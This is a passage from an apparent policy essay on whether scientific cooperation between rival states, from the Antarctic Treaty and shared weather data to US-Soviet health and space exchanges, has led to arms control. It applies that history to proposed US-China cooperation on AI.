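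The decline of both industries also made cooperation easier, because governments had painful adjustments to make and could use help with the costs. Monnet also had the support of the United States, which had already financed European recovery through the Marshall Plan. No third party has comparable influence over both the US and Chinese governments.

Even with these advantages, cooperation did not carry over into defence. In 1954, two years after the Community began work, the French parliament rejected a treaty for a common European army. Stanley Hoffmann, the best-known critic of neofunctionalism, later generalized from such difficulties, arguing that success in the "low politics" of economic coordination would have little or no effect on the "high politics" of security and sovereignty. Haas replied that the line between the two was not so clear and that European integration would eventually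 cross it.

Both had some supporting evidence. Haas originally thought spillover would be more or less automatic and would produce a European political community by about 1970. But in the "empty chair" crisis of 1965–66, the French president Charles de Gaulle paralysed the Community by withdrawing his representatives from its meetings, and in the 1970s Haas declared his own theory obsolescent. Integration later revived, and in the Maastricht Treaty of 1991 governments committed themselves to a common currency, which they had rejected several times as too great an intrusion on sovereignty. Ruggie and colleagues count the euro as a major success for Haas's argument, although they think the wish to bind a reunified Germany to its neighbours also played a major part.

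The euro shows that economic cooperation can extend to matters close to the core of sovereignty. But this took four decades, and by then the countries involved were mostly military allies. Neofunctionalism also has no timetable for spillover, as Ruggie and colleagues point out, so its defenders can always explain a failure by saying that spillover is late. A government deciding whether to rely on spillover for a frontier safety agreement needs to know roughly when to expect it.

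Later versions of the theory allow for other outcomes. Schmitter, a student of Haas, described cases in which states set up more specialized bodies without giving them real authority ("spill-around"), keep cooperating without changing their institutions ("muddle-about"), or withdraw from earlier commitments ("spill-back"). Cooperation can also become "encapsulated", continuing in its own field without affecting anything else. A successful US-China weather model could easily end up this way, and its managers might welcome that because it would keep the project out of political fights.

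### Haas's test on the International Labour Organization

Haas studied the International Labour Organization (ILO) in *Beyond the Nation-State* (1964) to find out whether the process worked outside Europe. The ILO has set labour standards since 1919 and gives unions and employers seats alongside governments. It should have been a favourable case because it had a long history, dealt with workers' rights and welfare, and already included the groups that Haas expected to drive integration.

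Haas coded more than forty years of ILO conventions and found few of the consequences his theory predicted. The new introduction to *Beyond the nation state* (Ruggie et al., 2008) gives the main reason. The ILO had built up a meaningful body of labour law, but governments, unions and employers lacked common beliefs and interests, so they could agree on little beyond neutral technical services. The organization's leaders had limited room to push for more.

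Haas tested only one organization, the ILO. He had planned to compare it with the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, which would have been even more relevant to proposals about farming, but his family left Geneva before he could do the research because his young son Peter developed bronchitis. In retrospect, Ruggie and his co-authors also consider the ILO a rather unusual body, so its failure to transform its members doesn't settle whether other organizations could transform theirs.

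In the same book, Haas examined whether people who learn to cooperate in one field apply the lesson in another. This is the most important question for the AI proposals, and his later work suggests that people usually don't apply the lesson elsewhere. Ruggie and colleagues place European integration at one extreme of the many areas of international cooperation Haas studied, and UN peacekeeping, which he saw decaying over time, at the other. Most of the areas in between remained self-contained, and Haas saw little evidence that work in them taught the participants anything new or led to wider cooperation.

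Haas had also asked in *International Integration* (1961) whether states elsewhere could imitate Europe's success or use the techniques developed in Brussels and Luxembourg. He was sceptical. He expected that if other regions did integrate, they would do so for their own reasons, without demonstrating any universal "law of integration".

### What Europe had and rivals lack

Haas later said that spillover could create new political communities only in places with industrialized economies, strong interest groups and parties, and leaders who compete for office under constitutional democracy (quoted in Rosamond, 2005, *The Uniting of Europe and the Foundation of EU Studies*). He took some satisfaction in having predicted that Latin America, where these conditions were weaker, would not readily integrate. Other scholars whom Rosamond discusses add that the economies must depend on each other before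 the process starts.

The United States and China are both industrialized and trade heavily with each other. But Chinese unions, firms and professional bodies can't campaign against government policy or help vote the government out, as the groups in Haas's theory could. Chinese ministries, provinces and companies do press for their own interests, and Ruggie and colleagues allow that political systems without Western pluralism may have functional equivalents. Such groups might well defend a profitable health project, but they would have much less influence over a decision about military uses of AI.

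According to Ruggie and colleagues' synthesis of Haas's work, states cooperate where concerns about welfare at home outweigh concerns about national power, and organizations solve problems best when leaders can separate the task from questions of power and status. Leaders can do this with weather forecasting but not with frontier AI. That separation makes forecasting easy to share, but it also makes cooperation on forecasting unlikely to affect cooperation in other fields.

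### Friendly states sign more of everything

Statistical studies can cover many more cases than Haas could, but they must deal with the common-cause problem on a large scale. An invented example shows how badly this problem can mislead. Suppose there are 100 friendly pairs of states and 100 hostile pairs. Of these, 80 friendly pairs and 20 hostile pairs have a science agreement. Security agreements exist in 50 per cent of friendly pairs and 5 per cent of hostile pairs, whether or not the pair has a science agreement.

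In this example, joint science has no effect on the chance of a security agreement, which for a hostile pair is 5 per cent with or without a science agreement. But a researcher who ignored friendship would find security agreements in 41 of the 100 pairs with a science agreement and 14 of the 100 pairs without one, so joint science would seem to nearly triple the chance.

Researchers try to avoid this mistake by comparing pairs of states that are similar in trade, alliances, type of government and military power. In *The Third Leg of the Kantian Tripod for Peace* (1998), Russett, Oneal and Davis did this for 1950 to 1985, concentrating on pairs with a realistic chance of fighting, such as neighbours and pairs that included a major power. Pairs that belonged to more of the same international organizations had fewer militarized disputes, meaning threats, displays or uses of force. This supports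 the idea that shared institutions help prevent conflict. But the study counted all memberships equally, whether in a fisheries commission or a military alliance, so its results can't show whether technical cooperation made any difference.

In *Do Intergovernmental Organizations Promote Peace?* (2004), Boehmer, Gartzke and Nordstrom separated the organizations by purpose and structure. They found that the ones that reduced disputes had a security mandate and highly developed institutions, and that disagreement among members weakened even these. This is the most important statistical result for the AI proposals, because a body for sharing crop advice has no security mandate. Pevehouse and Russett's *Democratic International Governmental Organizations Promote Peace* (2006) is also discouraging for the US-China case, because it found that the benefit came from organizations whose members were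 mostly democracies.

None of these studies measures whether cooperation in one field leads to an agreement in another. States can avoid fighting without signing anything, and a frontier safety agreement would require them to accept restrictions. The causal direction is also uncertain, because governments tend to join organizations with states they already get along with, and to leave or neglect those organizations when relations break down.

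### Rivers and networks of treaties

Cooperation over shared rivers is more like the weather project, since neighbours have practical reasons to manage rivers together even when they dislike each other. Ide and Detges (2018), in *International Water Cooperation and Environmental Peacemaking*, compared pairs of states over time and found that those with a history of positive interactions over water were more likely to shift later towards more peaceful relations. The cooperation came first, as it would if it carried over into other fields. But the association held particularly for pairs that were not in acute conflict, and governments that expect better relations may start with water because it is easy.

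India and Pakistan cooperated on water for decades while their relations stayed bad. The Indus Waters Treaty, which they signed in 1960, survived their wars of 1965 and 1971. Engineers from both countries exchanged data and met regularly for more than sixty years, but the dispute over Kashmir continued and both states built nuclear weapons. India suspended its participation in April 2025, after an attack on tourists in Kashmir. The two governments did agree in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, but fear of such an attack explains that agreement more simply than their cooperation on water does.

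In *Network Dynamics and the Evolution of International Cooperation* (2013), Kinne modelled how bilateral agreements form, on subjects from commodities to fisheries and cultural exchange, treating them as links in a network of states. Two states were more likely to sign an agreement if both already had agreements with the same third parties. States that had signed many agreements also attracted more, and states tended to choose partners that resembled their existing ones.

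Kinne's explanation is that outsiders can learn from a state's existing agreements how trustworthy it is and what terms it prefers. This would be a form of carryover, but it works through a state's whole record and its other partners, so it differs a little from the claim that Washington and Beijing would learn to trust each other by sharing forecasts. More ordinary factors could also explain part of the pattern. A state with a large foreign ministry and a varied economy will sign more agreements of every kind, and standard treaty text is easy to reuse.

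The finding also applies only weakly to the United States and China. Both already have agreements with most of the world and many partners in common, so outsiders would learn almost nothing from another one on weather. A pattern that covers agreements on fisheries and cultural exchange also may not extend to limits that a government could gain from breaking in secret.

### What the averages mean for rivals

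Most pairs of states have little reason to fight each other, so averages across all pairs are better evidence about ordinary diplomacy than about two leading powers that each fear falling behind. Studies of what affects the benefits of cooperation have found them to be larger where members agree with each other, share democratic institutions or are not already in acute conflict. These findings mostly suggest smaller benefits for such rivals.

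Comparing each pair of states with itself over time controls for lasting differences between pairs, such as geography and old friendships, but not for a thaw in relations that produces both a joint laboratory and a later arms treaty. To rule that out, a researcher would need cases where joint work began or ended for reasons unrelated to politics, such as a budget cut or a broken satellite, and such cases are rare among rivals.

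Selection can also hide a real benefit. Governments sometimes create joint bodies because they expect trouble, as when two states that quarrel over a river set up a commission to manage it. If the commission prevents some disputes but the two states still have more than friendly neighbours do, a simple comparison will make the commission look useless or even harmful. Carryover between rivals may therefore occur even though the statistical evidence for it is weak.

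## Did the International Geophysical Year and shared weather data lead to arms control?

The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 is worth studying in detail because averages across many pairs of states can't show how one agreement came about. It is the usual example of science leading rivals to arms control, and many of the American records are open. *The International Geophysical Year* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) gives the same standard account as Turekian and Gluckman, that the scientific programme produced the treaty. *The political origins of the Antarctic Treaty* (Bulkeley, 2009) calls that account a "creation myth" that flatters earth scientists and combines an important truth with a good deal of misinformation.

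### Eighteen months of measurements

The International Geophysical Year (IGY) ran from July 1957 to December 1958. Scientists from 67 countries took coordinated measurements in fourteen fields, including weather, gravity, cosmic rays, the aurora and the earth's magnetism. Both superpowers took part, after the Cold War had seriously interrupted exchange between their scientists for a long time. Mainland China stayed out in protest at Taiwan's participation.

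The organizers set up World Data Centres to archive the results and make them available to everyone. One was in the United States, another in the Soviet Union, and others in Europe and Japan. The host countries paid for the centres, and the system lasted until 2008.

The armed forces had their own uses for the data. According to Korsmo's *The genesis of the International Geophysical Year*, the US Navy needed reliable information about the polar regions and the ability to operate in sea ice. The military also wanted radio links that worked during magnetic storms and auroras, and understanding those disturbances required polar observations.

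The satellites were even more sensitive. In 1955 both governments announced that they would launch satellites for the IGY, and the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957 on a rocket designed as an intercontinental missile. American officials had noted in a secret 1955 policy paper, NSC 5520, that a scientific satellite could help establish a right to fly over other countries in space, which they wanted for later spy satellites. In August and September 1958 the United States secretly exploded three nuclear devices high above the South Atlantic. It measured the effects with Explorer 4, a satellite it had presented as part of the IGY, and so used the scientific program as cover for a weapons experiment.

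### From stations to a treaty

Seven countries claimed parts of Antarctica, and the claims of Britain, Argentina and Chile overlapped. The United States and the Soviet Union recognized none of the claims and reserved the right to make their own. *The Eisenhower Administration's Formulation of U.S. Antarctic Policy, 1953-1959* (Dobransky, 2014) finds that the plan for the IGY revived this dispute because governments expected a rush of activity on the continent. In 1954, American policy was to seek an agreement only among friendly claimants. Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, persuaded the National Security Council to keep the Soviet Union out of any negotiations.

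According to the Australian Antarctic Division's *Around the world in 365 days*, the twelve countries that worked in Antarctica during the IGY agreed to set their territorial claims aside while it lasted. An American meteorologist spent the winter of 1957 at Mirny, the main Soviet base, while a Soviet colleague worked at the American base, Little America.

The US government regarded the truce as temporary. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 328th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1957) records that, days before the IGY began, President Eisenhower's advisers planned to announce an American claim once the IGY was no longer a major consideration. They also planned to reduce the number of American stations, and Eisenhower doubted that the country would need any permanent ones.

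Soviet activity changed their minds. In the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at a Department of State-Joint Chiefs of Staff Meeting* (10 January 1958), the diplomat Robert Murphy worried that Moscow might base a claim on its IGY work, which was supposed to have no political implications. The United States would not know what to claim in reply if it did.

The two sides met again two weeks later, on 24 January. According to the State Department's memorandum of the meeting (1958), Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the navy, complained that the Americans lived up to their international agreements and the Soviets did not. Ambassador Paul Daniels, who was preparing the American proposal, answered, without defending the Soviets' reliability, that an international arrangement would give the United States a better chance to observe what they were doing.

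The same reasoning prevailed in the National Security Council. According to its summary for 6 March (National Security Council, 1958), Secretary of State John Foster Dulles, Allen's brother, had originally wanted to exclude the Soviet Union and claim large areas. He now thought exclusion was impractical, since most of the other countries would not support it and only force could remove the Soviets, and he wanted to demilitarize the whole continent. Eisenhower expected "a very tough inspection problem" but approved the policy over the Joint Chiefs' objections.

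On 3 May 1958, Eisenhower invited the eleven other countries that had worked in Antarctica during the IGY to negotiate (Eisenhower, 1958, *Statement by the President Concerning Antarctica*). He praised the IGY as the most successful example of international cooperation he knew of and proposed to continue that cooperation after the programme ended.

Diplomats from the twelve countries then held 60 confidential meetings, followed by a six-week conference in Washington. Phleger's *Memorandum From the Head of the Delegation to the Conference on Antarctica* describes one dispute. Australia and Argentina proposed allowing non-military nuclear explosions only after notice and consultation. The Soviet Union preferred to prohibit them altogether but could also accept a treaty that didn't mention the subject. The final text prohibited all nuclear explosions on the continent.

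The treaty also bans military bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests, while letting soldiers and military equipment support science. It freezes all territorial claims without settling them. Each original party may send observers to inspect any station, and everything in it, at any time. The US Senate approved the treaty by 66 to 21, and the opponents doubted that anyone could trust the Soviets to keep it.

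### How much did the science contribute?

The best argument that the IGY helped produce the Antarctic Treaty is a comparison with an earlier failure. In 1948 the United States proposed a joint arrangement for Antarctica, and every claimant except Britain and New Zealand rejected it (Muntean 2025, *One century of US policy toward Antarctica*). In 1958 all seven claimants accepted the invitation to the treaty conference. Muntean thinks the IGY helped because it had shown that the superpowers and countries with conflicting claims could work together in Antarctica. The Soviet delegate to the conference, Vasily Kuznetsov, also listed the IGY among the "favourable conditions" for the treaty.

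But Muntean gives a second reason. The United States had meanwhile adopted an idea, first suggested by Julio Escudero of Chile, that countries could keep their claims as long as they didn't enforce them, and everyone else could go on rejecting those claims. A government could therefore sign without conceding a dispute it had kept up for decades. The IGY had tried out a temporary version of this arrangement, so its contribution and Escudero's are hard to separate.

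The military stakes were also low. The historian Peter Beck argues in *Fifty years on* that governments cared less about using Antarctica than about denying it to a rival. He quotes John Heap, a long-serving British polar official, who attributed the treaty to a "fear of chaos" over the claims and insisted that the negotiators had no altruistic motives. In March 1958, Burke doubted that bases in Antarctica would even be feasible. Dulles agreed that nobody was likely to use the continent for military purposes soon, but compared it to Alaska, whose value few people had foreseen when the United States bought it.

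The United States could sign with very little trust because the loss from Soviet cheating would have been small, and free access for observers made it smaller.

The order of events partly supports the standard story, since the stations came before the negotiations. But proposals to internationalize Antarctica were older than the stations, and Bulkeley traces them back to 1910. An Indian telegram of March 1956 in the Wilson Center's archive shows India reassuring the countries with territorial claims about its own initiative, which was prompted partly by worries about the atomic age.

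The IGY was linked to the Antarctic Treaty mostly through the participating states and their stations. It determined which twelve governments negotiated, and the treaty continued its exchange of data and personnel. Diplomats and lawyers ran the talks. American scientists generally favoured an international arrangement, as Daniels told the Joint Chiefs, and Burke replied that such enthusiasm was sometimes not for the best.

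Eisenhower warmly credited the science in public, but the summary of the Council's private discussion on 6 March doesn't record anyone mentioning the IGY's cooperative spirit. Members talked about Soviet bases, rival claims, propaganda and the cost of enforcement. Officials may not mention what they take for granted, so this omission isn't conclusive, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that joint science had changed their opinion of Soviet intentions.

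The Arctic is the most useful comparison. IGY scientists worked there too, and the United States ran a drifting research station on an Arctic ice floe, but no demilitarization followed. Musto (2019), in *Antarctic Arms Control at 60*, notes that the Arctic includes Russian and American territory and that both countries' nuclear submarines have patrolled it for decades. The two regions differ in other ways, and cooperation was probably closer in the Antarctic. Still, the same governments took part in the same scientific programme in both regions and demilitarized only the Antarctic, where they had almost no weapons.

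The IGY also contributed to the treaty by bringing the Soviet Union to Antarctica. Time's *The Antarctic Thaw Over the Ice* reported during the conference that three of the four active Soviet bases stood on land claimed by Australia. In 1954 the United States could still plan to leave the Soviets out of the negotiations, but by 1958 it couldn't, because they had bases there and showed no sign of leaving. Joint science thus helped bring about the treaty partly by making the political problem worse, rather than by building trust.

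A more attractive argument is that the IGY helped with timing. Beck thinks it fortunate that the governments signed the treaty about five months before the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane and relations collapsed. Khrushchev had visited the United States in September 1959, and talks on nuclear testing were making progress. The IGY hadn't caused this improvement in relations, but it had left a working arrangement that diplomats could turn into a treaty before relations worsened again. Without that arrangement, they might well have run out of time.

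### Where the Antarctic model spread

Arms control in Antarctica slightly affected disarmament talks elsewhere, although the Eisenhower administration had liked that this seemed unlikely when the negotiations began. Musto shows that the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 copied some of the Antarctic wording almost exactly, and that officials on both sides treated the Antarctic Treaty as a precedent for the 1971 treaty against placing nuclear weapons on the seabed.

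This was carryover from one arms control agreement to another, so it is weak evidence on whether cooperation on weather forecasts or crop advice could have started the process. The inspection rules also carried over less easily than the prohibitions. The United States wanted Antarctic-style access in space, but the Soviet Union argued successfully that visits to stations on the moon and other bodies would need notice and reciprocity for safety reasons.

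### The cold line

Weather data is a more direct test, because weather is the subject people now propose for cooperation on AI. In September 1961 President Kennedy proposed to the United Nations that countries cooperate on weather prediction and eventually weather control. After John Glenn orbited the earth in February 1962, Khrushchev proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union pool their efforts in space, and Kennedy listed weather satellites first among possible projects.

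Hugh Dryden of the American space agency NASA and Anatoly Blagonravov of the Soviet Academy of Sciences reached an agreement in Geneva that June. It covered weather satellites, measurements of the earth's magnetic field, and radio experiments using Echo 2, an American balloon satellite that reflected signals. Each country would build and launch its own equipment and then exchange results, so neither had to give the other access to its rockets.

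The United States and the Soviet Union set up a dedicated link between Washington and Moscow to exchange weather data, known as the "cold line". At first it carried ordinary weather observations. The United States had been flying weather satellites since 1960, but the Soviet Union had no comparable pictures to send until 1966, and these often arrived too late or were too poor to be of much use to forecasters. The Echo 2 experiments in 1964 had modest results. Both countries kept the arrangement going, though the United States got less out of it than it had hoped.

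No progress on security clearly resulted from this cooperation. Four months after the Geneva agreement, the two countries came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. They agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests in the summer of 1963, before the cold line was in regular use. The Cuban crisis explains the hotline much better than the weather project does, and the test ban came out of negotiations that had been going on since 1958, when experts held a conference on detecting nuclear explosions.

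The Outer Space Treaty is a somewhat better candidate for an arms control agreement that scientific cooperation helped produce. In a single resolution in December 1961, the UN General Assembly set out early legal principles for space and asked the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) to study how satellites could improve weather forecasting. Diplomats who worked on peaceful uses of space therefore encountered the legal questions too. But the treaty's main arms control provision, a ban on stationing nuclear weapons in orbit, suited the US and Soviet militaries because ground-based missiles were cheaper and easier to control.

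### The World Weather Watch

The same UN resolution led to a much more successful project, the World Weather Watch, which the WMO approved in 1967. National weather services run their own stations, balloons and satellites and exchange the data in standard formats over a common network. The system's three world centres were in Washington, Moscow and Melbourne. Forecasters everywhere still rely on this exchange, and AI weather models are trained on archives that it helped to fill.

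Sharing weather data works well largely because countries have good reason to cooperate. Each gets far more data than it contributes, and if one stopped reporting, the others would see an obvious gap on their maps.

American and Soviet meteorologists cooperated through this system for more than two decades of the Cold War, but no arms control agreement appears to have come from it. This looks like what Schmitter called "encapsulated" cooperation. The system still succeeded in giving its members the better forecasts they wanted.

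### From rainmaking to the 1977 convention

The nearest thing to carryover from weather cooperation to arms control occurred within meteorology. In 1946 American researchers found they could make some clouds release rain or snow by dropping particles into them, and both superpowers later developed civilian programmes. Soviet scientists were especially interested in protecting crops from hail.

From 1967 to 1972 the United States also used the method in war, secretly seeding clouds over the Ho Chi Minh Trail in Southeast Asia to lengthen the rainy season and make the supply routes impassable. Its aircraft made more than 2,600 flights, but nobody could establish how much extra rain fell. The operation began in the same year that the WMO approved the World Weather Watch, when Washington and Moscow were already exchanging satellite pictures. Sharing weather data did not stop the United States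 from trying to use weather as a weapon.

Journalists exposed the operation in 1971 and 1972. In 1973, the US Senate called for a treaty against environmental warfare, and the National Academy of Sciences urged the government to seek a UN resolution reserving weather modification for peaceful purposes. Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev agreed at their July 1974 summit to hold talks, and a few weeks later the Soviet Union asked the UN to take up the subject. After three rounds of bilateral talks, the two governments presented identical draft treaties in August 1975, and the Environmental Modification Convention opened for signature in May 1977.

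Civilian expertise probably helped, because scientists who had worked on cloud seeding could tell officials which techniques were realistic, and negotiators needed that knowledge to define what they were banning. In the Academy's appeal, researchers also pressed their own government to restrict a hostile use of their work. But the immediate cause was the scandal over a weapon that had been used, and the talks began during a period of détente that produced many other agreements. There is no good evidence that exchanging weather data made the two governments trust each other more on this subject.

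The convention is also narrow. It prohibits hostile use of techniques with "widespread, long-lasting or severe" effects on another party. An agreed understanding defines "widespread" as covering several hundred square kilometres, "long-lasting" as lasting months or about a season, and "severe" as involving serious disruption or harm. The convention does not ban smaller operations or research, and it grants no inspection rights. A state that suspects a violation can request a committee of experts or complain to the UN Security Council, where both superpowers had a veto.

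### Giving up what nobody much wanted

In the Antarctic Treaty and the weather convention, the superpowers gave up military options that they either did not have or did not value highly. The American military had tried rainmaking, but it had no reliable way to produce effects on the scale that the convention covers. Such bans can still be worthwhile. The Antarctic ban has lasted for more than sixty years, and Dulles's argument about Alaska was reasonable. A government may also find it easier to give up a weapon before its armed forces have built bases and careers around it.

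A limit on training frontier AI would differ from these precedents because the United States and China already have frontier systems and expect large gains from better ones. The precedents more closely resemble a promise to avoid a particular use of AI that neither military has found valuable. They are least encouraging about inspection. The Soviet Union let foreign observers walk freely through its Antarctic stations, where it had little to hide, but continued to resist intrusive inspections at home.

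## Do joint programmes in health, farming, space and climate survive political crises?

Weather services kept exchanging data through most of the Cold War, but other joint programmes between rivals have been easier to stop. They need visas, travel money and an agreement that both governments must renew every few years. A government that is angry about something else can refuse to renew it, often with little harm to itself.

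### Polio and smallpox

American and Soviet doctors worked together on polio before their governments had any general agreement on exchanges. According to a 1975 review by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, an outbreak in the Soviet Union led Soviet and American specialists to visit each other's countries early in 1956. *Russian–United States vaccine science diplomacy* (Hotez, 2017) reports that the American virologist Albert Sabin then began working with his Soviet colleagues Mikhail Chumakov and Anatoli Smorodintsev and sent them strains of his oral vaccine. When the Soviet health minister obstructed the trials, Chumakov went directly to the Kremlin. Soviet doctors gave the vaccine to 10 million children and eventually to 100 million people under 20, according to Hotez's earlier *Vaccine Diplomacy*. The Soviet invasion of Hungary in November 1956 did not stop the work.

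Cooperation on smallpox started more slowly. Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, proposed a worldwide eradication campaign to the World Health Organization (WHO) in 1958, but the campaign had little money for years because the United States was backing one against malaria. Manela, in *A Pox on Your Narrative*, explains that President Lyndon Johnson took up the smallpox proposal in 1965, when the Vietnam War was damaging America's image in poorer countries. The United States then provided much of the money and the Soviet Union most of the vaccine. Smallpox was killing about two million people a year in 1967 and was eliminated within ten years. Competition for influence in the Third World gave both governments a reason to support the campaign, and because the WHO ran it, neither had to keep renewing an agreement with the other.

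But the Soviet Union was also preparing smallpox as a weapon. A senior official of its biological warfare programme revealed in 1992 that the Soviets had developed a highly lethal strain and secretly stored a large amount of it, as Not Even Past recounts. Moscow had signed the 1972 convention banning such weapons, but the convention had no inspection system. Years of work with Soviet smallpox experts had not shown the Americans whether Moscow would keep that agreement.

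### Eleven agreements in three years

The programmes of the 1970s were much broader, and their political purpose was explicit. President Nixon told Congress in June 1972 that habits of cooperation would give both countries a "steadily growing vested interest" in good relations. The two governments signed eleven agreements between 1972 and 1974. The first four covered science and technology, the environment, health, and space. Agreements on agriculture, oceans, transport and atomic energy followed in 1973, and on housing, energy and artificial hearts in 1974. The United States Studies Centre in Sydney counts 250 working groups under these agreements.

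The space and science agreements of 24 May 1972 came only two days before the missile defence treaty and an interim agreement on offensive missiles. Arms negotiators had been meeting since November 1969. NASA had begun the approaches that led to the space agreement only in October 1969, and talks on docking spacecraft started in 1970. If earlier cooperation helped bring about the arms agreements, it was the smaller exchanges that had been running since 1958.

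GAO found that the new programmes had started badly. By the end of 1973 a joint commission had approved 44 science and technology projects, but most of the activity was meetings about how to cooperate. The information exchanged had been "of little technical benefit to the United States". In one water project, an American letter sent in May got a reply in August, and the translation reached the responsible office at the end of September. Most of the work had no separate budget, so project leaders took travel money from their own programmes.

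Both sides also bargained over access. After Soviet officials refused three times to let Americans visit a large dam, the US government turned down a Soviet request to see the Grand Coulee Dam. The Soviets then arranged a two-day tour through an American company that had supplied equipment for the dam, and the US government lost its bargaining power. On computers, the Americans deliberately moved slowly, sharing theory but holding back hardware and software.

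Later assessments were more favourable. American agencies and the National Academy of Sciences produced more than 25 evaluations in the 1970s and early 1980s. According to the National Research Council's *Scientists, Engineers, and Track-Two Diplomacy* (2004), these found that the best projects had specific aims and roughly equal expertise on both sides, and that little militarily sensitive technology had leaked to the Soviet Union. Carey's *Science, Technology and Superpowers*, which reviews the main study of the science and technology agreement, reports that a few of the agreement's eleven working groups did respectable work and several achieved little. Some groups that started late had hardly begun work when the agreement ended.

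### The handshake in orbit

Apollo-Soyuz was by far the most expensive project. On 17 July 1975 an American and a Soviet spacecraft docked in orbit, and for two days their crews visited each other and carried out five joint experiments. GAO expected the mission to cost the United States $250 million, on top of $100 million worth of equipment left over from the moon programme. *History of U.S.-Soviet Cooperation in Space*, a 1985 congressional study, gives a final figure of $214 million for the flight, again without the leftover equipment. The entire environmental agreement had cost American agencies about $500,000 by September 1973.

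The project kept to its schedule while others fell behind. GAO thought this was because it had a clear goal, enough money and fixed procedures for communication, including regular telephone calls, and because neither side could finish its part without the other. The project also made the Soviet space programme somewhat more open. Soviet officials announced the flight in advance and gave NASA previously withheld details of an accident that had killed three cosmonauts. NASA had a practical reason to ask for these details, because American astronauts were about to board the same type of spacecraft.

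After the Apollo-Soyuz flight in 1975, neither the United States nor the Soviet Union needed the other's spacecraft. In 1977 they renewed their space agreement for five years and began studying a joint flight of the American shuttle and a Soviet Salyut space station, possibly in 1981. By 1978, amid disputes over human rights, the White House doubted that it wanted another expensive spectacle with Moscow, and the plan was dropped. American and Russian spacecraft did not dock again until 1995, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

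### What Washington cut after Afghanistan

After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, the United States cut funds for joint science and banned high-level contacts. It let the agreements on space, energy, and science and technology expire after the Polish government imposed martial law in 1981, and stopped talks on renewing the transport agreement after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner in September 1983. A government paper written soon afterwards, now in the Reagan Library's *Treaties & Agreements* folder, put activity under the seven remaining agreements at less than 20 per cent of its 1979 level.

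| Agreement | American participation in 1982, as a percentage of 1979 |
|---|---|
| Atomic energy | 75 |
| Health and artificial hearts | 54 |
| Transport | 50 |
| Environment | 45 |
| Agriculture | 21 |
| Science and technology | 11 |
| World oceans | 5 |
| Energy | 0 |

Farming was among the first areas of cooperation to be suspended. The United States stopped all work under the agricultural agreement in January 1980, the same month it restricted grain sales to the Soviet Union. President Reagan lifted the grain embargo in April 1981, after American farmers had campaigned against it, but the exchanges did not resume until the summer of 1982. Two Americans then spent four weeks collecting over 500 samples of wild forage plants, at a cost of about $9,300. As functionalists would expect, the farmers defended the part of the relationship that paid them, but plant collecting had no comparable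 lobby.

Moscow also used farm cooperation as leverage. American officials wanted their agricultural attaché to travel around the Soviet Union and report on harvests, but the Soviets would in effect allow this only if the agreement's senior administrators met, and American sanctions had blocked that meeting.

Health work lasted better. One heart disease study followed 1,648 patients, about a third of them Soviet. Doctors in each country treated their own patients and sent the results to a data centre in Seattle. Researchers also ran parallel trials of a cancer drug now known as carboplatin. These programmes survived partly because suspending them would have wasted years of records, and because the work could go on with few visits. They also survived because the US government chose to spare them, saying it was continuing work of particular benefit to the United States, especially in health,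 environmental protection and safety.

Some US-Soviet space projects continued without a bilateral agreement. American instruments flew on Soviet probes to Venus and Halley's Comet through arrangements with West German and Hungarian partners. The United States, Canada, France and the Soviet Union kept developing a satellite system that picks up distress signals from ships and aircraft, and in October 1984 they agreed to move it from testing to regular operation. The system saved lives, and no single government could shut it down by letting a treaty with Moscow expire.

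Exchanges between the American and Soviet academies of science were only partly insulated from politics. After the Soviet government exiled the physicist and dissident Andrei Sakharov in January 1980, the American academy suspended joint workshops but let individual scientists decide whether to continue their own visits, and these continued. It did not lift the suspension until 1985. By then its leaders had realized that their contacts in Moscow had become too weak for them to help persecuted scientists there, so the academy had lost much of the influence it meant to exert through the suspension.

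Both politics and budget cuts contributed to the decline. Academy exchanges fell from 167 person-months a year in each direction in the mid-1970s to 50 in the early 1980s, which the National Research Council attributes to budget cuts at the National Science Foundation. Because the cuts came at about the same time as the crises, they don't help separate the effect of exchanges from that of politics.

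### Did the exchanges help end the Cold War?

The strongest argument for the exchanges is their effect on Soviet citizens. Richmond (2009), a former American diplomat who worked on the exchanges for more than 20 years, estimates that over 50,000 Soviet citizens visited the United States under the cultural agreement between 1958 and 1988. He thinks that what they saw helped make Gorbachev's reforms and the end of the Cold War possible.

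His best example is Alexander Yakovlev, who studied American history and politics at Columbia University in 1958 and read more than 200 books he could not have read at home. Yakovlev later became a leading architect of glasnost, Gorbachev's policy of openness, and accompanied him to five summits with Reagan. Oleg Kalugin, a KGB officer who studied at Columbia that same year, called the exchanges "a Trojan Horse". The National Research Council likewise says scientific contacts contributed to the Soviet Union's collapse, because Soviet visitors saw how far their own system had fallen behind.

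Jack Matlock, who advised Reagan on Soviet affairs and later became ambassador in Moscow, placed more weight on trust. Krasnyak, who worked in his archive, reports that he believed lasting personal contacts affect how people make decisions and were a foundation for effective cooperation. She considers the 1985 exchanges part of the process that led to the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

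Yakovlev's story is real evidence, but his time at Columbia took almost thirty years to matter, and he returned from New York still a convinced communist. He also spent ten years as ambassador to Canada, so Columbia was not his only long stay in the West. Most Soviet exchange students were in science and technology, while he studied history and politics. A project on crop diseases would teach less about those subjects. And if joint work can weaken a government's hold on its people, Beijing has a reason to restrict it.

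The evidence for Matlock's argument is less direct. In the 1985 meetings that Krasnyak describes, Soviet participants argued that Reagan's missile defence programme was an attempt at military supremacy, and the Americans could not persuade them otherwise. Such talks can still help by showing each side what the other fears.

The sequence of events also suggests that political progress came before renewed cooperation. American and Soviet arms negotiators returned to the table in March 1985. Eight months later, at the Geneva summit, the two governments signed a cultural agreement that, according to Richmond, resumed exchanges suspended in 1980. In August 1986 officials agreed on thirteen programmes to carry out what Reagan and Gorbachev had decided at Geneva (Reagan Library, 1986). The two countries signed a new space agreement in April 1987.

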